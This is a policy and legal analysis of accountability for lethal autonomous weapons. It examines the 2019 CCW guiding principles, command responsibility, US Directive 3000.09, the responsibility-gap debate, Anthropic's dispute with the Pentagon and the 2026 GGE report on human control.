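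Principle (h) was mainly an American idea. The United States argued that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate and so improve compliance with the law. Moyes objects that commanders can already comply, since they can always decide not to attack, suspend an attack or change its parameters. He is right about the legal duty, which binds commanders even when they lack better sensors. But a better sensor may prevent a commander from hitting people by mistake, and Moyes accepts that technology can reduce risk in this way. He would have preferred the principle to refer to reducing risk compared with weapons now in use.

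He finds more promise in principle (g), which looks like routine engineering advice. Because it applies to any weapon system and is not tied to a treaty, an assessment could cover sources of unpredictability, such as factors that affect a warhead's accuracy. It could also cover the harm that a type of weapon does over many attacks, which is not counted when each attack is judged separately under IHL.

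### Principle (d), clause by clause

Principle (d) is one long sentence, which Moyes calls awkwardly worded. Its subject is "accountability". A person can be accountable for an event, in the sense of having to answer for it, without having controlled it. For example, a ship's captain may have to answer for a collision that occurred while she was asleep. The principle also does not specify who must ensure accountability or who is to be accountable. A more direct conclusion elsewhere in the 2018 United Nations report is that humans must remain accountable at all times for decisions on the use of force.

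The phrase "developing, deploying and using" extends the principle to people who never go near a battlefield, such as the engineers who train target-recognition software and the officials who buy it. But the only means of accountability the principle mentions is the chain of command, which hardly applies to a contractor's engineers because they are normally outside the military chain of command.

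The phrase "in the framework of the CCW" could describe the weapons, the accountability or the whole discussion. Moyes thinks it narrows the principle. The CCW mainly concerns hostilities in armed conflict, while human rights law governs the use of weapons elsewhere, for example by police. On his reading, the phrase makes human rights law seem less relevant, even though the same sentence refers to international law in general.

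Principle (d) relies on "applicable international law" for its standard. It creates no new offence and no new duty for commanders. Who is liable, and for what, depends on law that already binds the state, such as the law of command responsibility. Because states have accepted different treaties, the answer can vary between them.

The words "including through" make the chain of command one part of accountability. A government that left a weapon outside any chain of command and relied on courts to deal with accidents would not meet the principle. A chain of command alone might not be enough either, but the principle doesn't mention any other means of accountability, so it gives an outsider little basis for saying that a particular army has too few.

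People quote the last phrase, "a responsible chain of human command and control". "Command and control" is a standard military term for the authority and systems through which commanders direct their forces. "Control" here is part of the name for an organisation, so the phrase does not guarantee that a person controls the weapon. "Responsible" likewise describes the chain, not any particular person in it. "Human" presumably excludes a chain in which software gives the orders, but it may be unwise to rely heavily on that word, because another passage of the 2018 report omits it from nearly the same phrase without explanation.

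The principle calls for human involvement in the organisation that uses the weapon, but it does not require anyone to control each engagement. The radar-hunting Harpy can easily satisfy it because a commander approves the area, an operator launches the weapon under orders, and the armed forces can investigate afterwards, even though none of them chooses the particular radar it attacks.

Records of the talks support this reading. In 2018 some delegations described a much stricter kind of subordination, in which people set and adjust the weapon's mission, make the concrete decisions on when and where to use force, and keep at least an intermittent communication link with the weapon. The principles include none of this. In a separate conclusion, the group said that human responsibility "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation "to the extent possible or feasible". According to the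 United Nations summary of 2019, delegations still disagreed about the need for real-time supervision, and some pointed out that many existing weapons do not allow it. They nevertheless stressed that all weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control, which states could agree on because it left the dispute about supervision open.

### Responsibility in (b) and interaction in (c)

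Principle (b) focuses more on the individual. It requires people to remain responsible for "decisions on the use of weapons systems" because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But such a decision may be to send a weapon into an area, and the principle does not state that each strike needs a separate decision. It adds that states should consider responsibility across the weapon's whole life cycle, which also draws attention away from the moment of attack.

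Moyes thinks that principle (b) should go without saying but is still useful. He points out that even opponents of autonomous weapons sometimes argue that a machine "will not be able to apply" the rule of proportionality. This argument treats a human duty as if it were the machine's. Principle (i), on not anthropomorphising the technology, helps prevent the same mistake.

Principle (c) is the only one that deals directly with human-machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction "should ensure" that the potential use of a weapon complies with international law, which is weaker wording than the "must" in principles (b) and (d). The interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of the weapon's life. States should consider the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole when deciding how much interaction is necessary.

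"Interaction" is also a much weaker word than "control". Someone who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on is interacting with a machine, though principle (c) would still exclude that arrangement because the person cannot ensure that any shot is lawful. The principle's standard is therefore existing law, and a state that believes its weapon will comply by itself could conclude that very little interaction is necessary once the weapon is in use.

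The reference to operational context may limit this conclusion. Moyes takes it to imply that at least some of the interaction should happen when people can consider the circumstances in which the weapon will operate, and that laboratory testing would not be enough. But he notes that a government could define the context as a specific operation or simply as "at sea". He calls (c) a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere".

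### Accountable but not reasonably responsible

Moyes gives principle (d) some credit for implying that any accountability gap would come from how people organise and manage the use of autonomous weapons. A government can therefore prevent such a gap, and can be blamed if one arises. Critics of autonomous weapons have often argued instead that the weapons would necessarily create a gap.

His main criticism concerns a commander who is accountable because she holds a position in the chain of command, but "not reasonably responsible" for what the weapon did because the institution above her authorised it to operate with too much freedom. Suppose her superiors clear a weapon to search a whole province for armoured vehicles for a week, and order her to launch it. On the fifth day it destroys a tractor. She followed every procedure. If the army punishes her, it does so for an outcome she could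 neither foresee nor prevent, but if it does not, perhaps nobody answers for the tractor. The army can claim to have met principle (d) in either case, since the weapon operated within a chain of human command throughout.

Moyes expects the problem to grow gradually. As armies adopt more autonomous weapons, they may get used to commanders being formally responsible for results they barely influenced. Responsibility could be spread so widely that no one holds it. He sees signs of this in British and Australian papers for the CCW, which treat autonomy as one part of a large system of procedures and assert that each procedure works.

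The states that favoured a broad wording had given their reasons in 2018. Some delegations said that no single touch point could describe the human role over a weapon's life, and they warned against treating "human in the loop" as a "silver bullet". They argued that spreading control over many stages did not dilute responsibility, because accountability applied at every stage. Some also held that existing law was enough, and delegations reaffirmed that individuals could be held accountable at every stage of a weapon's development. Others pointed out that IHL does not expressly use the term "human control", although it can be derived from the duty to comply with that law.

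This is partly persuasive, because a rule about the last moment before an attack would miss the decisions of whoever set the weapon's limits. But it assumes that responsibility is not lost when it is spread over many people, which looks doubtful in the case of the tractor. The assumption would hold if someone had to record who decided that a week and a province were acceptable limits, and if the person who decided had known enough about the weapon to do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for links of this kind between decisions and outcomes, but principle (d) does not require them.

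Moyes concedes that his case is also a failure of human management. An army could avoid it without any change to principle (d), by refusing to authorise weapons with so much scope. He objects that the principle gives no reason to refuse.

### The status of the principles

The principles are not legally binding. Their introduction says that the group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government that accepted them in 2019 remained free to support or oppose a later treaty. It also sets out what should guide "the continued work of the Group". Moyes infers that the principles were meant as guidance for further work, not as its product, and he cites principles (i) and (j) as confirmation because both refer to "potential policy measures" still to come. The chair's summary likewise lists the principles, together with new work on legal, technological and military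 aspects and the group's earlier conclusions, as material for a possible "normative and operational framework".

That phrase was deliberately vague, so some states could take it to mean a treaty and others political guidelines or something weaker. France and Germany had long called for a political declaration. They presented the same text as "11 Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states. Moyes remarks that this let them say they had delivered the declaration they had promised.

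The principles still have some political weight. No party blocked them under the consensus rule, so a government that later claimed a machine could bear responsibility for an attack would contradict a text it had accepted. They carry much less weight on human control, which they do not mention because the parties disagreed about it.

### From the 2020 commentaries to the 2023 declaration

In 2020 the pandemic disrupted the group's meetings, and its chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, asked governments to write down how they understood the principles and would apply them at home. He received 23 commentaries and working papers from 26 parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (a large bloc of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's SIPRI chapter on that year, describes the paper in which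 Kārkliņš collected the points they shared. The contributors agreed, among other things, that the principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle and that states need national measures to make lawful use possible. They also agreed that they had not yet worked out what type and extent of human involvement the law requires.

Governments made more concrete suggestions in the commentaries and at a meeting that September. Australia, Finland, Sweden and the United States proposed risk assessments, adequate training and more use of legal advisers to deal with weapons whose effects are hard to predict. Most delegations wanted legal reviews of new weapons. Germany and the United States thought that rigorous testing and user training would strengthen accountability. They and Brazil also suggested considering the accountability of designers and developers, which would begin to address people outside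 the chain of command, whom principle (d) does not cover.

Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United States, the Non-Aligned Movement and the ICRC proposed various measures for the weapon's operation itself, including limits on its tasks, its targets, and where and for how long it may operate, and requirements that commanders be able to supervise it, intervene or deactivate it. These go well beyond the wording of (d), and a strict enough limit on area and time would have prevented the attack on the tractor. But they were suggestions, and each government could choose among them. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the results, since states publish few of their weapon reviews. Chile and Switzerland complained about this.

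The group also returned to "human control". Bruun reports that it agreed in September 2020 that human control should guide any future framework, and that states saw human control as a process for complying with IHL throughout a weapon's life. But Russia did not attend, and the United Kingdom and the United States preferred to speak of "human-machine teaming". States also disagreed about whether the guiding principles were ready for use at national level. Finland and France thought they were, while the Non-Aligned Movement wanted further work on them first. The group considered the principles again in 2021 and noted that they "may be further developed and elaborated", but Digital Watch records that it could not reach consensus on conclusions.

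The United States used almost the same phrase outside the CCW, in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and other governments have since endorsed. The declaration also ties accountability to use within a responsible human chain of command and control, but applies this to military AI in general, including systems that are not weapons. It is not legally binding either, and it does not require a person to approve individual attacks.

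## How a chain of command assigns responsibility

Principle (d) leaves existing law to determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. In that law, "responsible command" covers both the kind of organisation that may fight for a state and a commander's liability to punishment for crimes her soldiers commit. Both assume that the chain of command consists entirely of people.

### Responsible command in existing law

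The Hague Regulations of 1907 gave militias and volunteer corps the same rights and duties as a regular army only if they met four conditions. One was that they had a commander responsible for his subordinates.

Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to be under a command responsible to the state for its subordinates' conduct, and to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Under article 87, commanders must prevent breaches, report or punish those that occur, and make sure their soldiers know the rules. Under article 86, a soldier's breach does not absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and did not do what they feasibly could to stop it.

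Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes this failure a basis for criminal guilt. Prosecutors of a military commander have to prove that:

- the commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces;
- those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
- the commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances;
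- the commander did not take the necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to refer it to prosecutors;
- the crime resulted from the failure to control the forces properly.

A captain who hears that one of her platoons is shooting prisoners and does nothing can be guilty even if she shot no one herself. "Effective control" here means the actual ability to prevent or punish such crimes, whatever the organisation chart shows. Australia has joined both treaties. The United States has joined neither, but it accepts a form of command responsibility.

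### Why a weapon cannot be the subordinate

Command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime, and an autonomous weapon that takes the platoon's place cannot commit one. The court can try only human beings, and war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. A weapon that destroys a tractor because the tractor resembles a tank has neither. The commander also cannot train the weapon to follow the Geneva Conventions or have it court-martialed. An engineer can correct its software, but this repairs the weapon rather than punishing it.

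The person who uses an autonomous weapon is the attacker, so a commander who sends one into a crowded town, knowing that it will kill civilians indiscriminately, commits a crime herself. Command responsibility still applies between people. If a lieutenant repeatedly and deliberately launches the weapon at a market, and his captain reads the reports without stopping him, the lieutenant commits the crime as the subordinate, and the captain can be held responsible as his commander.

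Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, a careless commander can be guilty of crimes her soldiers committed because she should have known what they were doing. When she uses a weapon directly, the International Criminal Court generally requires proof that she intended the harm or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If an army replaces soldiers with machines, carelessness could therefore be enough to convict a commander in fewer cases.

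### One weapon, from design to inquiry

Defenders of long chains of command reply that the moment of attack is the wrong place to look for control. Australia set out this view in its 2019 paper on a "System of Control", a companion to a 2018 paper (Digital Watch, *UN GGE on LAWS*). The controls start with the legal framework and end with an evaluation after the operation. Australian diplomats had earlier asked for talks based on how modern armed forces exercise control, and said that unpredictable systems have no military utility (Australian Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*).

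The Canberra Working Group (2020), a group of scholars and practitioners, made a similar argument about aircraft. Several states use the same control procedures for piloted and remotely piloted aircraft, and the group expected autonomous aircraft to need only small changes to those checks. That is plausible for airworthiness, but less so for target selection, where an autonomous aircraft would take over a decision the crew now makes.

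The case of the weapon that mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle, on the fifth day of a week-long search of a province, is a good test of how a chain of command assigns responsibility. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), gives much of the detail about who must approve such a weapon.

*Design.* Officials decide what the weapon is for, and engineers build the target profile. The engineers know the sensor and the training images, but not the province. The requirements and design files record their decisions. If the training images included no farm machinery, the error began at this stage, perhaps without anyone noticing that they had made a decision. Designers may also receive little guidance. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's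 *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of them said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.

*Testing.* Test officials decide whether the weapon works well enough. They know how it performed on a range, and the directive calls for testing under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If their report shows that the weapon mistakes one tractor in fifty for an armoured vehicle, everyone further along the chain needs to know that. But the Pentagon's operational test office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

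*Legal review.* Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by that article but conducts its own reviews, which the directive requires before development and again before fielding. The lawyers know the test results and the intended use. They could approve the weapon for open desert but not for farmland, and would record that condition in a written opinion, which is usually secret. They cannot judge an attack that nobody has planned yet, and later changes to the weapon may require a new review.

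A lawyer who reviews only the munition may miss the source of an error if separate software sends the weapon its targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

Lawyers may have little time as well. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo under which they should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that any refusal must come with a signed explanation. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he has since reissued the memo, so the deadline may have changed. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer much like the previous model,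 but it would leave little time to question a thin test report on a weapon that has to tell tanks from tractors.

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. They mostly rely on summaries from their staffs, and their signatures stay on record. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this approval for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes a provision that would give the Pentagon 30 days to notify Congress of any waiver, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

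A senior command issues written rules of engagement, which set out which kinds of target its forces may attack and who may authorise an attack. The command knows the political aims and the general course of the campaign, but little about any particular location.

*Mission planning.* Staff officers choose the area and the time limit, and a commander approves them. They have maps, intelligence about civilians and probably a manual for the weapon, and they could find out that the harvest has begun. At this stage somebody turns an approved weapon into one that searches farmland for a week, so the order should name that person and give the reasons for both limits. If the test figure and the lawyers' condition reached the planners, they knowingly accepted the danger to farmers. If neither did, whoever failed to pass them on is at least partly at fault.

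The commander at the launch site decides to activate the weapon. She knows the latest local reports and the contents of her order. A log can record the time, software version, area and target profile. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the directive requires anyone who authorises or directs the use of such weapons, or operates them, to act with appropriate care and within the law.

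*Inquiry.* An investigating officer decides what went wrong and whom to refer for discipline or prosecution. Under the 2012 version of the directive, the strike on the tractor is an "unintended engagement". The definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The investigator may lack the weapon's own data, because a munition that explodes destroys its memory unless it has already transmitted the contents. In that case the log and the order are the best evidence of what people decided, and only the earlier files can show whether they had been warned.

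The procedures can assign responsibility for the tractor if people pass what they know down the chain and the records survive. But a government can complete every stage of Australia's sequential model without passing on the crucial number.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2026

The directive still uses the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each target. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added an approval flowchart and a working group, but it set no major new limits on development, according to Breaking Defense.

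The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines a chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so software has no place in it. The memorandum also ordered an annual review and gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed in March as last revised in January 2023. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* had urged the department to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people use "autonomous weapons" for very different systems.

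Congress may make "appropriate" more specific. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the phrase into law and require supervision, a way to intervene, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft still largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. If the provisions become law, these records would be very useful to the officer investigating the tractor.

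The directive also depends on offices with enough staff to apply policy. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and a council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained in 2025 of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what" at the department.

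### A supplier that sets limits

Companies build many of these systems, and one of them, Anthropic, has tried to restrict how the Pentagon may use its Claude AI models. According to Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?*, Anthropic was negotiating a planned $200 million deal to prototype military uses of AI. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports in *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* that Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026.

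Courts have since reached opposite results under two statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority took seriously the possibility that a constrained model could shut down during an operation. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge saw no legitimate concern of this kind.

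The government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, welcomed the September ruling because no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". His objection is strong if a supplier can switch off a system during a mission, since a commander would then have to answer for a failure caused by someone outside her chain. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company has this power. A contract that excludes a use is different because the government knows the limit before it signs and can refuse the terms or buy elsewhere.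 Even so, officers might have to decide during an operation whether a weapon counts as "fully autonomous", and the supplier might disagree.

Anthropic also said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The company knows how its product was designed, and planners need such information whether or not the company has any right to restrict the product's use. If the department buys a system for all lawful uses despite a warning like this, it should keep the warning on file so that an inquiry could ask who read it. The department would also find it harder to blame the supplier for the kind of attack the supplier had advised against.

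### Guilt, accountability and liability

The question of who is responsible for an incident may need several answers. In July 1988, for example, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner, but people decided to fire. No court convicted anyone, and the navy did not discipline the captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

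Command accountability can work without any suggestion of a crime. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He could say this because he had weighed the reports himself and could explain his choice. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting it decide.

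| | Criminal guilt | Command accountability | State liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | An individual | An officer or official, to superiors | The state, to another state and sometimes to victims |
| What matters | A crime and a guilty state of mind, or the conditions of article 28 | The duties of a post and how its holder performed them | A breach of international law by the state's forces |
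| Usual result | Conviction and punishment | Reprimand, loss of command or retraining | Reparation, such as compensation |
| The tractor | Unlikely, unless someone knew it would be hit | The launch commander, and whoever set the area and the week | Possible, if planners neglected a feasible precaution |

### The responsibility gap as an argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He was writing about learning machines in general, whose makers and operators cannot predict everything they will do, and thought society had to give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied similar reasoning to war and drew a stronger conclusion. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

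1. People are fairly to blame for a death only if they could have foreseen it, at least in outline, and prevented it.
2. Autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people whose deaths nobody could have foreseen, even though everyone took proper care.
3. The weapon cannot bear the blame, because punishment means nothing to it.
4. So nobody is fairly to blame for some of these deaths.
5. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
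6. So armies may not use autonomous weapons.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for reckless deployment. A commander may be unable to predict which tractor a weapon will hit, but if she knows that it confuses tractors with tanks and launches it over farmland anyway, she has foreseen the resulting death "in outline". Autonomy by itself therefore does not excuse the user. This reply also fits the tracing condition, which traces responsibility to earlier decisions.

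Criminal law covers only some of the conduct for which a chain of command holds people responsible. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones, whereas the International Criminal Court usually requires intent or near-certain knowledge. An army can still punish carelessness under its own disciplinary rules.

Some deaths occur without anyone having been careless. Suppose that the tests were thorough, the lawyers attached sensible conditions, and the planners chose empty land, but the weapon killed a family driving across it in an unusual vehicle. Defenders of autonomous weapons can say that this is an accident, as when a well-made shell falls short, and that ordinary wars already involve many deaths for which nobody is to blame. If so, Sparrow's demand for someone to blame would rule out far more than autonomous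 weapons. The demand is more convincing as a warning that armies could come to accept many more such deaths if machines made more of the choices. Armies publish too little about their errors for outsiders to know whether this is happening.

Another reply is to hold the state responsible. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. It cannot avoid this responsibility by blaming its software. But there has to be a violation, and a reasonable mistake after proper precautions may not be one. Victims also need somewhere to bring a claim. When relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and the makers of Aegis in an American court, an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars claims arising from combat.

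In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof argues that states should pay for serious violations of IHL caused by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation without proving a crime. Crootof favours strict liability, so victims would not have to prove fault. A state that skimped on tests to save money would then bear more of the cost of its errors. However, states would have to agree to this, and those that want the weapons have little reason to do so. The proposal also does not fully answer Sparrow, who wanted a person who could fairly be blamed. War torts would compensate the family in the unusual vehicle even if nobody deserved punishment.

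### The moral crumple zone

An army can also find someone to blame too easily. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety operator was watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the test system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had failed in her job. But she alone was convicted, although Uber had designed that job, which required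 her to watch a car that rarely needed intervention.

The commander who launched the weapon that hit the tractor is exposed to blame in a similar way. Her name is in the activation log, while the decision to leave farm machinery out of the training images may be recorded in a contractor's files from years before. If the investigators stop at the log, they can discipline her, but the weapon may return to service with the same fault. To avoid this, they need access to the design, test and planning files, and the authority to question the people who signed them, including those who outrank her.

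## What states agreed about human control by 2026

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 leave out the phrase "human control" because the CCW parties could not agree on it. In September 2026 the same parties adopted by consensus a report which affirms that armed forces need control and human judgement to use lethal autonomous weapons lawfully. The report is not binding. In the last week of talks, governments removed much of the earlier drafts' content and reversed the order of "control" and "judgement", so that "human" now clearly describes only the judgement.

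### How the rolling text developed

In May 2023 the GGE adopted a report which, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), requires states to comply with international law throughout the life cycle of these weapons. That November the CCW parties asked the group for something closer to a draft treaty, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", to be formulated by consensus (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could work on the text without giving up their position.

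The group's new chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a first draft from states' proposals and presented it at the second session of 2024. Diplomats called it the rolling text because he kept reissuing it. The group met formally for thirty days over three years to work on its mandate. In den Bosch said afterwards that the text had helped delegates move from political positions to legal, military and technical detail, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

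The rolling text carried a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did, so a government could raise no objection to a phrase for two years and still reject it in the last week of negotiations.

Support for a treaty grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). That December the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, urged the CCW parties in resolution 80/57 to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

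Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might fail to agree on the outstanding issues, and that even if it did agree, treaty negotiations might not start before 2027. At the March 2026 session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" in which states would reach agreement by deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

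### From the December draft to the adopted report

The *Rolling text* of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its version of 18 December 2025, contains the wording that the group had provisionally accepted before its final year. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, issued another version in June 2026 and turned it into a draft report in July (CCW/GGE.1/2026/CRP.1). A revised draft, Rev.1, followed in the last week. The final report is CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, according to UNODA's list of documents.

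The report is dated Friday 4 September, but the group adopted it in the early hours of Saturday. The chair had stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on its last day.

Human Rights Watch lists many of the late changes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on them. Statements by the chair and several delegations cover most of the rest.

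| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Legal standard | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
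| Targets | Military objects only | Restriction dropped |
| Modified weapons | A review of significant changes | Left for later talks |

How far the legal standard changed is a little uncertain. Human Rights Watch says that the report narrows the scope to IHL alone, whereas in den Bosch, the chair, said the control requirement serves compliance with all international law that applies in armed conflict. His version resembles a compromise that the United Kingdom had proposed during the week. Panama had argued for a broad reference because human rights law and customary law also apply in war, while Israel had wanted to refer only to IHL so that the text would not bring in obligations from other bodies of law. If the chair's description is right, Panama can still make its argument, although the report no longer includes it.

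Human Rights Watch also says that states cut references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft did not contain these words, so states must have added them in 2026 and cut them within months. Two of them are on Article 36's list of what makes control meaningful, and traceability is close to the links between decisions and outcomes that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want engineers to build. The report keeps a requirement that people can understand the use of the weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. This offers some protection, but it does not require that the weapons themselves make such understanding possible.

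### Which weapons the report covers

The December draft's characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system was close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. It covered combinations of weapons and other components. A system counted even if an operator had set the target's parameters.

Some delegations proposed defining the category by a system's main function or by what its designers intended it for, but the group did not accept these proposals. A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch read his understanding of the paragraph, then numbered 25, into the record. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the category depends on what a system can do. An army could not take a drone out of the category by calling it a surveillance aircraft if the drone can also find and attack targets by itself.

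He also explained the expression "specific group of targets", which seems to mark an exception. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects from which the weapon selects targets.

On this reading the Harpy is a lethal autonomous weapon system, because its operator chooses only a class of target, enemy radars. A missile fired at a group of aircraft that the pilot has identified on radar would probably not be one. The anti-tank shell that delegates discussed in 2018 is harder to classify, and the answer may depend on whether the gunners aimed at a column they knew about or at a place where they expected tanks.

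The word "lethal" was a separate problem. The December draft made clear that the possibility of using a weapon only to injure people or damage objects did not exclude it from the category. Drafters later added "with lethal force", which Israel welcomed in a debate transcribed by the United Nations. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports a rights group's complaint that the definition had been watered down. The chair's reading suggests that the category is still fairly wide. No delegation challenged that reading when he invited comments, but it is an understanding recorded at a meeting, and a government that dislikes it may later cite the wording of the paragraph instead.

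### "Control and human judgement"

The December draft stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects complied with the law. "Human" most naturally applies to both nouns. Den Bosch's proposal for the last week instead used "control and human judgement", which leaves open who or what exercises the control. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that much of an afternoon's debate concerned this change, in what was then paragraph 36.

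Israel supported the new order and had objected to the old one for some time. It feared that readers would take "human judgement and control", as a single concept, to mean that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates, though it accepted that this was only one possible reading. Israel held that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon, and that none of this implies continuous supervision.

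The United Kingdom had a different reason. It argued that armed forces control their people and equipment in many ways, and that human mechanisms are only one part of this. For example, a timer that shuts a weapon down after an hour would limit the attack without anyone acting when the hour ends. In the British view, the judgement that the law requires must remain human. The delegation gave the example of the proportionality judgement in article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which people make and control measures then put into effect.

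Portugal had argued earlier that day that control must be inherently human. Panama preferred the old wording and said the group existed because states were concerned about weapons that would operate without human control. It added that such control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) had likewise recommended adding "human" to both words.

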